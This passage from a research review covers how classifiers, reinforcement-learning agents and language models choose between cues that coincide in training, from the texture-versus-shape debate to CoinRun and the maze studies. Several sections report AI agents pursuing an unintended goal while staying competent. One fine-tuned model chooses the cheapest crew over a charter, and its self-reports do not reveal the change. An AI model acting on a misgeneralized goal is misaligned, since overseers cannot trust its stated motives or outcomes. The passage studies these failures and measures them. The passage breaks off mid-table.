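People in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised both cues in many pictures and chosen shape because the icons showed outlines. Geirhos and colleagues had also given instructions to two further groups. The group told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. The group told to ignore shape and go by texture still had a shape bias of about 70%, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024).

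Geirhos and colleagues took this as evidence that people use shape by default and find it very hard to ignore. But both groups used the same icons, so changing the instructions doesn't rule out an effect of the icons. A simpler explanation is that people could not identify some of the textures, which may account for part of the 95.9%. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the people told to go by texture and found that they named the right texture only 14.2% of the time, a failure by the standard of a control task.

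A later test supports this explanation. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name the shapes or textures in pictures from the original set and from a new one. They measured agreement between people with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the original pictures, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

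### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used 800 ordinary photographs rather than images with conflicting cues. They weakened one cue in each photograph and measured how much accuracy fell. To disrupt global shape, they cut a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing their answers from written names instead of icons.

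The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
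| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced performance the most in every case. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. They suggest that the networks in the original experiment may also have relied on local shape, because the texture pictures contained recognisable parts of objects.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the alterations differed in strength. On the researchers' measures, which give an unaltered picture a score of 1, smoothing left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling with the finer grid left a shape score of 0.18. The stronger alteration may account for part of the larger fall. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for other reasons.

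Even if shape and texture were altered equally, this test would not put them in conflict. As with Reynolds's pigeons, a network that can classify images without texture might still classify by texture when the two cues disagree. The high score on images with weakened texture is therefore compatible with the preference for texture that Geirhos and colleagues observed.

The test is better suited to comparing networks that undergo the same alterations. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on medical and aerial pictures, using the same basic method. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, the medical networks depended more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture. The architecture was the same each time, so the differences must come from the pictures and labels.

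### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

The ratio leaves out every picture that a network labels by neither cue. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, though it identifies each cue ten times as often.

When Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects from half size to a quarter, the shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1%. Multiplying each figure by the share of pictures that received either a shape or a texture answer shows that shape answers fell from about 50% of all pictures to 38%. The shape bias still rose because texture answers fell proportionally more, from 7% to under 5%. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the number of shape answers rose along with the shape bias.

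Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. If a network's first guess is "rabbit", which is not on the list, and its second is "cat", the score counts "cat" as its answer. With the limited list, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 20% of the original pictures and the texture in 30%. With all the ImageNet categories, the averages fell to 4% and 21%. Removing the limit therefore strengthens the lean towards texture. There is also a case for keeping it when comparing networks with people, who had only those 16 options.

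Style transfer also doesn't separate the cues cleanly. Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on each category in the conflict pictures with their accuracy on silhouettes and line drawings. Accuracy on the "shape" cue correlated with accuracy on line drawings but not on silhouettes, so it seems to reflect local contours more than overall form. Accuracy on the "texture" cue was also related to accuracy on pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

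Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures. Half come from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and half from ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Kim and colleagues isolated the relevant cue in each picture and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct label among all the categories:

sensitivity = average of 1 / rank of the correct label

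A correct label scores 1 if it is the network's first guess, 0.5 if it is the second, and 0.01 if it is the hundredth. Each network gets one score for its sensitivity to shape and another for its sensitivity to texture. Its shape preference is its shape score divided by the sum of the two.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 by this measure, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. The new figure measures how well the network recognises each cue in pure form, not which one it follows when both are present. Kim and colleagues picked categories in which either cue would be easy to recognise, and a different selection could raise or lower the score.

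Kim and colleagues tested their new measure, REFINED-BIAS, mainly by checking whether it rose for training methods that ought to encourage networks to use shape. It did so more consistently than the original measure. Adversarial training, which makes networks resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture, raised the shape bias on the original pictures but had no significant effect on the new score. Kim and colleagues count this in favour of REFINED-BIAS because they see no reason for such training to favour shape. The check therefore depends on whether they are right about which training methods should favour shape.

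### A training diet based on infant vision

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that gradually became sharper, more colourful and richer in faint detail, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25.

An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% on the original conflict pictures. The version of the diet that most favoured shape raised this to 90%, higher than any other model compared, including much larger vision-language models (models that answer written questions about pictures). Another version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the network without the diet (65.0% against 63.0%). A stronger preference for shape therefore need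 not reduce accuracy, although it did in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

In a version of the diet that reached a shape bias of 85% with all three changes, the change in contrast alone produced 73% and blur alone only 41%, although most earlier work of this kind had concentrated on blur. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the stages of development, the network made fewer choices based on shape, even though the range of alterations stayed the same.

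The researchers also tested the networks on pictures made without style transfer, in which the elements of a scene together form a large abstract shape. The network trained with the diet named the shape in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Two vision-language models of the time, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, named it in 15.2% and 21.2%, even though they were prompted to look for a shape. The diet's effect therefore extends beyond the disputed conflict pictures, although the network still missed most of the shapes.

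### Asking vision-language models to use another cue

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports that prompts can shift a vision-language model's shape bias in either direction, but that it is hard to make a model go completely against its default. People told to ignore shape had much the same difficulty.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on seven other conflicts. Each picture combined two or three objects, and the model had to choose one label from a list of 16. None set shape against texture, but the closest conflict combined the low spatial frequencies of one object, which carry its broad, blurred form, with the high frequencies of another, which carry edges and fine detail. Edges are part of an object's shape, so a preference for high frequencies is not the same as a preference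 for texture.

| | Chose low frequencies, neutral prompt | Chose low when asked for low | Chose high when asked for high |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 67.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 63.1% | 58.2% |

No model preferred low frequencies nearly as strongly as people did, and the models differed in which frequencies they favored. Prompts changed their choices only moderately, though they worked almost perfectly on other conflicts. For example, when a picture had a word printed over an object, the right prompt made these models choose the word at least 98% of the time.

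Gavrikov and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models represent. Linear classifiers recovered the two frequency cues with at most 72% accuracy from any layer, compared with 96% to 99% for a printed word and the object behind it. The researchers then trained a small set of extra inputs to the part of the model that processes pictures, without changing the model itself. With these inputs, InternVL3.5-8B followed either frequency band in more than 98% of its relevant answers, so its weak response to prompts did not reflect a fixed limit on which cue it could follow.

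### How much of the texture claim survives

The original observation is easy to reproduce. Tartaglini and colleagues found a strong preference for texture when they left the pictures unchanged, as did Wolff and Wolff. Geirhos and colleagues also found one in a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of conflict pictures, while networks trained with language guidance followed shape more often.

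The same convolutional architecture can favour either shape or texture, depending on its training pictures and how researchers crop or blur them. A trained network can also switch from texture to shape when only the test pictures change. Convolutional networks are therefore not inherently biased towards texture. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way follow texture much more than people do when texture fills the picture. People could hardly identify many of those textures, so even this difference may reflect what people and networks can recognise as much as what they prefer.

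## Reinforcement-learning agents whose goal has two matching cues

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment such as a video game, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. If the rewarded object always lies in the same place and has the same colour and shape, the training is ambiguous, because the agent can earn full reward either by going to that place or by looking for that colour and shape.

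A classifier gives one answer per picture, but an agent has to take many steps to reach a goal. When the cues conflict, the agent may go to the wrong goal or fail to reach any goal. Of these two failures, only the first shows which cue the agent follows.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. In the original version, the character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward.

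Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up whenever the coin is in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* to test their company's training method. Their ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent therefore probably got most of its coins by accident. The researchers think it did slightly better than the crude policy because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

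Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have had some influence on them. But Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, suspect that such agents don't detect the coin at all. They trained two helper networks to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask an expert for its next move. The network given the game's images triggered a request 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The network given only the agent's internal activations triggered requests less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and seemed to rely on ledges instead. This evidence is indirect, since the second network may have failed to use information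 about the coin that was present in the activations.

### How many levels must separate the cues

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test. This is inoculation, as in the experiments on sentences. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere within the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to collect them elsewhere.

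The 2% figure doesn't hold in other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small mazes and varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the unintended one.

| Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share of separating levels needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
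| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

The researchers also proved that ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place if separating levels are rare enough. Suppose the reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels separate the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly on every level loses at most α in average reward. If α is no larger than ε, and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average reward, training may never correct the agent.

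The proposed remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, which is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so those levels come up more often. When 1% of levels separated the two cues, every version of this method taught agents to reach the cheese in the corner maze, where ordinary training failed. The method works less well when the best possible reward is hard to estimate, as in the maze with keys and chests.

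### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one, and so earns little reward. They call it a capability failure when the agent can no longer do anything sensible.

Researchers do not always distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that gets stuck when the goal or the lava around it moves, and calls this goal misgeneralization. It looks more like a capability failure by Langosco and colleagues' definition.

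A practical check is to score the agent on the conflict levels as if the unintended goal were the right one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this and found that agents with low reward for the intended goal would have earned high reward for the unintended one. These agents also did well on ordinary levels, so they had not lost the ability to find their way.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal R. The other is that it is a "device", a fixed rule d that turns what it observes into an action. Each explanation gets an average probability over all the goals or devices on a list:

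p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × P(d)

If the first probability is higher on average and the reward is low, the agent has the wrong goal. The researchers tried this test on four kinds of path through a grid. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so the explanation with the lower number is better.

| Path | Pursuing a goal | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
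| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders randomly unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The method correctly classified only the memorized route as a device. But a program written by the researchers produced these paths, so the result isn't direct evidence about the trained CoinRun agents. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments.

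The result also depends on which devices are on the list. In this test, a device could observe only the type of square in front of it. A device that knew its own coordinates could go to the usual place from anywhere without having a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

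The main evidence that the CoinRun agents hadn't memorized a route is that they handled newly generated levels, but this doesn't show what they were heading for. In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so an agent could have learned to go to the wall, and comparing "go to the coin" with "go to the end of the level" doesn't test that rule.

Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chooses actions had learned to move right rather than to reach a particular place, so the two parts had learned different cues.

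### A yellow line, a red line and a yellow gem

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to cross the red line to get there. This looks like the preference for colour in image classifiers.

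Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found the simpler problem that the agent could see very little of the objects' shapes. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The objects that remained were one to four pixels in size.

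They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In the main experiments, they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object. Trained agents typically needed 4 steps, while an agent moving at random needed 96.

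They also measured how often an agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object first. This happened about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

Most agents trained on the yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape would not produce this difference, since neither line was yellow.

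The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
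| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it uses only the green channel, it can't see a red line, so choosing a yellow gem over a red line doesn't show whether it prefers colour to shape. The same agent can see both objects when the line is green and the gem is yellow.

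Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, with the colour channel each one used depending on its random seed, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second.

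The channels don't explain all of the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, and expected them to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half chose the gem, and the researchers don't know why.

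Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A study with three or four seeds would almost certainly have missed this behaviour.

### Preferences among many objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave maze agents a much wider choice of objects. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes, and trained copies of these agents on a second object. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

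To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score V, as in chess ratings:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent that wandered into objects at random would not produce such a consistent order.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. This may be partly because the objects in this maze were up to 16 pixels across, which made their shapes easier to see. The preference also depended on the shape: an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. With only one seed per agent, some of these differences may be due to chance.

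Agents also continued to value the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a cue, the agents learned less about the new cue. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its cues, and training raises those values until the sum reaches a fixed level.

Suppose that level is 10 and all cues are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives 5 to "red" and 5 to "cross". A red diamond then starts at 5 and needs 5 more, which "red" and "diamond" share equally. "Diamond" ends at 2.5, half what it would have gained without the red-cross training. Pigeons that had already learned one cue similarly made little use of cues added later.

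The full model also lets some cues gain value faster than others. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that left out the order of the stages predicted them almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

### Robots and language models that use tools

The same test applies to robots that learn from demonstrations instead of reward. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers on two tasks, each with its own written instruction and camera angle. They then swapped the camera angles and counted how often the robot completed the instructed task and how often it reached for the bowl that matched the camera angle. Any remaining trials were other kinds of failure.

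Controllers trained on the same demonstrations behaved very differently depending on the pretrained vision-language model inside them. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, even though it was much smaller than some controllers that did. A version of SmolVLA without the earlier training on robot actions also never followed it, but was worse at completing the instructed task. A controller can therefore ignore the camera angle and still fail to follow the instruction.

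Earlier training can also draw an agent to an object that has no use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model moving through a grid was drawn to a key even after the researchers had removed the door. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used reward to train language models that could search the web or run Python code. Half of the training questions were factual and half were mathematical. In one version, every factual question began with a label resembling an entry in a web index, so both the label and the kind of question indicated when to search. Adding the label to simple maths problems raised that model's search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%, compared with a rise from 0.1% to 1.5% for a model trained without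 the label.

Attaching labels that suggested code to the maths questions in training did not cause a similar rise in Python use on factual questions. The model had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, so it may have had no reliable habit of using Python for the labels to trigger. The wording of the labels also mattered. When the researchers attached the code labels to factual questions instead, the labels raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 percentage points.

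The needless searches barely affected accuracy on the simple maths problems, which was 83.0% with the web label and 84.4% without it. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward, so it would not cover this case, and a test that checked only the final answer would not detect it.

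## Large language models given examples that fit two rules

A large language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without a change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lets them put an ambiguous training set in the prompt. The prompt lists texts whose labels fit two rules, then adds an unlabelled text on which the rules disagree, and the model's next word is taken as its answer.

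In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 by giving it examples that fit two rules. In one of their prompts, the labels could depend on either sentiment or topic.

| | Movie review | Restaurant review |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | In the prompt: label 1 | Conflict: 1 by sentiment, 0 by topic |
| Negative | Conflict: 0 by sentiment, 1 by topic | In the prompt: label 0 |

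Each prompt had 16 examples, eight for each label, and no instructions. The researchers drew three random sets of examples for each pair of cues and tested the model on 1,200 conflict cases. They scored each rule by the share of cases in which the model's answer, 0 or 1, matched the rule's.

### The cues GPT-3 followed

Si and colleagues compared davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-002, a version also trained to follow instructions. The tests date from January 2023, so the results are for early large language models.

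The researchers took the main cue in each task from the labels of an existing dataset and paired it with several alternative cues. The last two columns show how often each model followed the main cue when the cues conflicted.

| Texts | Main cue | Some of the alternatives | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Sentiment | Topic, length, final punctuation mark | 89.3% | 97.3% |
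| Online comments | Toxicity | Religion or gender mentioned, length | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Pairs of sentences | Whether the first implies the second | Genre, shared words, negation | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Passages with a yes-or-no question | The answer | Question word, passage length | 38.2% | 73.4% |

Both models followed sentiment over the final punctuation mark at least 98% of the time, even though the mark is a single character and sentiment depends on the meaning of the whole review. But davinci followed sentiment over topic in only 56.1% of the cases where the two conflicted.

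On the last two tasks, davinci seemed to prefer surface cues, but it may simply have been unable to do the tasks. Another experiment, in which the researchers replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only the main cue, helps to check this. Even then, davinci followed the main cue in just 53.2% of the sentence pairs and 54.1% of the questions, close to chance. With the same change, the models followed the main cue only 51.1% and 57.5% of the time on toxicity, so their even split on the online comments doesn't show that they could use both cues equally well and had no preference.

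### Label words and instructions

Si and colleagues then tried four ways of steering the models towards a chosen cue. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, added a one-sentence explanation to each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones that separated the cues. The table shows how often the models followed the alternative cue when steered towards it, averaged over all the tasks.

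| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Examples that separate the cues | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Instructions worked only on the model that had learned to follow them. For that model, explanations worked better than eight examples that ruled out the main cue.

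The gap was largest when the alternative cue was whether a question used a form of "be" or "do". With ambiguous examples, text-davinci-002 followed this cue in 20.3% of cases. Examples that separated the cues raised this to 31.1%, and the label words "be" and "do" raised it to 99.9%. Those label words came with a short prompt, "Question word?", so this condition was partly an instruction.

Bayes' rule shows why wording can matter more than examples. If the examples and the wording are independent once the rule is fixed, then

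P(rule 1 | prompt) / P(rule 2 | prompt) = [P(examples | rule 1) / P(examples | rule 2)] × [P(wording | rule 1) / P(wording | rule 2)] × [P(rule 1) / P(rule 2)]

Ambiguous examples make the first ratio 1, but the wording can still strongly favour one rule. For example, someone who wanted a question answered would be unlikely to label it "be" or "do".

The last ratio reflects what people usually ask for. A model's training text probably includes many discussions of whether a review is positive and very few of whether it ends in an exclamation mark. Following sentiment may therefore be a sensible guess about what the user wants rather than a sign that sentiment is easier to detect. Pretraining also gave RoBERTa preferences on its ambiguous tasks, but those tasks included no user request to interpret.

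Comparing results on comments and reviews helps to show whether a model ignores a cue because it is strongly biased toward another or because it can't detect the cue. The researchers told text-davinci-002, in almost the same words for both, to say whether the text was longer than 40 words. This instruction raised its use of length from 54.1% to 80.4% for comments, where the competing cue was toxicity, but only from 1.4% to 18.9% for reviews, where the competing cue was sentiment. The model could evidently judge length to some extent, so its answers on reviews probably reflect a bias toward sentiment, unless length is much harder to judge in reviews.

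Difficulty better explains the results for another cue, which is whether every word in the second sentence of a pair also appears in the first. None of the four methods made text-davinci-002 follow this cue in more than 51.9% of cases. Si and colleagues suspect that the cue is hard for models to recognise. They also suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task, which would explain why examples that contradicted the familiar task sometimes had little effect.

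### Strings of bits

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) uses strings of ones and zeros, which, unlike reviews, have no topic or sentiment to hint at what a user might want. The simple rule copies the first bit. The complex rule takes a majority vote of three bits, such as the second, fourth and fifth. With those three bits, both rules give 1 for "11011", but for "10100" the simple rule gives 1 and the complex rule gives 0.

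The researchers tested GPT-4 on 50 prompts in each condition, using strings of five, six or seven bits. After ambiguous examples, its answers matched the simple rule in cases where the two rules disagreed. When the examples fitted only the complex rule, a majority vote of three bits, its answers agreed more with that rule, so it had some ability to learn it. GPT-4's preference for the simple rule could still partly reflect how it interpreted the prompts, since a person who writes such a puzzle is more likely to have the first bit in mind than a vote of three arbitrary bits.

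Deora and colleagues explain the preference with small transformers that they trained from scratch on random sequences. In some sequences, the next symbol depended only on the previous symbol, and in others it depended on the previous three. The second family includes the first as a special case, so it can explain any sequence that the first can. For a long sequence,

log P(sequence | s) ≈ fit − [V^s × (V − 1) / 2] × log T

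Here s is the number of earlier symbols that matter, V is the number of different symbols, and T is the length of the sequence. With three symbols and a length of 300, the penalty is about 17 nats for s = 1 and 154 for s = 3. If both families fit about equally well, the simpler one ends up far more probable, even when both were equally likely beforehand.

In the coloured-shapes example, two fixed rules kept their prior odds no matter how many ambiguous examples the learner saw. Here the comparison is between families of rules. The larger family spreads its probability over many more possible sequences, so it assigns less probability to those that the smaller family can also explain.

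The preference for simplicity also depended on training. Transformers trained only on sequences with three-symbol dependence did not switch to simpler statistics when these suited the prompt. A model may need training on simple tasks before it favours simple explanations.

Larger models may also rely less on surface cues. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) describes a test without ambiguous examples, in which language models compared two entities on a numerical property. The surface cues were the entities' popularity, their association with words for size, and their order in the question. For the smallest models, these cues predicted each choice better than the figures the model itself gave for the entities. The figures became more predictive for larger models.

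### Fine-tuning on restaurant reviews

Fine-tuning gives a model far more examples than a typical prompt and changes its weights. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an ambiguous training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, in which every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative review does. The researchers set aside 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern as a conflict set. They report that a model trained on the ambiguous set learns to predict positive sentiment whenever a review mentions ambiance.

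By contrast, GPT-3 followed sentiment at least 95% of the time when sentiment competed with the presence of "food" or "nice" in a prompt. The models and cues differ too much to attribute the difference in results to fine-tuning alone, but thousands of examples could teach a model a shortcut that it would not have inferred from 16.

The wording of the prompts used in fine-tuning can also change what a model learns. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews in which ambiance predicted sentiment, with an instruction to rely on that link, and then measured its accuracy on reviews in which the link was reversed. "Inoculation" here means giving the model such an instruction during training, not adding disambiguating examples. The aim is for the model to behave better once the instruction is removed.

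However, *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that a model can learn to behave a certain way only when a fixed phrase or format from its training data appears. A model that ignores ambiance in the test might still follow it when given the training instruction again.

### Two motives for the same choice

With language models, the competing explanations for a training example can be motives or personas as well as properties of the text. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats a model's answer as a mixture over possible personas:

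P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

If one persona fits every training example, fine-tuning makes that persona more likely on all prompts, including those on unrelated topics. The model cannot separate the task from the persona using the training data, because the two always appear together.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a test that can put two motives in conflict. A model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that never mentions cost. The charter first rules out unqualified crews, then gives priority to the one with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. The researchers could change the prices so that the two motives led to the same crew or to different ones.

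Before this task, they trained the models on documents about clerks who followed the charter, documents about clerks who minimised cost, or unrelated text. All the models then received the same general training in following instructions and were fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments. In some versions, 164 of these (2%) distinguished between the two motives. The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after training on 190 million tokens of documents. Each cell gives the percentage of conflict cases in which the model chose the charter's crew, then the percentage in which it chose the cheapest.

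| Earlier documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 92 / 5 | 13 / 82 |
| Unrelated text | 37 / 55 | 77 / 9 | 5 / 92 |
| Lowest cost | 5 / 92 | 38 / 46 | 0 / 62 |

The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable, including 38% in the bottom-right cell.

When all the examples were ambiguous, the model's choice depended almost entirely on the earlier documents. But 164 examples were enough to make the charter-trained model choose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues describe a reversal in both directions, but the cost-trained model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew.

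These results don't reflect an inability to learn the charter. After fine-tuning only on examples that favoured it, every model tested followed it in at least 92% of conflict cases. That includes Gemma 3 4B, the smallest, which followed the charter only 11% to 12% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, regardless of how many charter documents it was given.

Most conditions had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Four versions of Gemma 3 27B trained on different amounts of unrelated text chose the charter's crew in 26% to 43% of cases. The documents' effect on GLM-4.5-Air was much larger than this 17-point spread.

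About half of the documents also included worked examples of assignments, so they taught more than a motive. Removing the examples from the charter documents lowered a Gemma 3 12B model's charter choices from 65% to 37%, compared with 22% for a model given unrelated text. Much of the effect therefore came from examples of how to apply the charter.

The training method also mattered. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples on the same ambiguous task, without letting the model reason first, charter documents raised charter choices by only 8 percentage points. When the model could reason first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

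Asking a model about its motives would not have revealed the change in its choices. The charter-trained GLM-4.5-Air models described the charter equally well and expressed about the same preference for rules over profit, whether or not their fine-tuning included the 2% of examples that favoured the cheapest crew. Giving charter-trained Gemma 3 27B models the full list of rules in the prompt noticeably raised how often they chose according to the charter, but telling them to act as a dispatcher, or to follow the charter without listing its rules, did not.

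## What control tasks establish, and the confounds they leave

A learner may follow colour instead of shape on conflict cases for reasons other than a preference for colour. It may be unable to detect shape, or may learn shape more slowly. The conflict cases may confuse it, or it may be following a third property that usually goes with colour. Each possibility needs its own check, and most of the experiments described so far included only some of these checks.

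| Possible problem | Check | An experiment in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|
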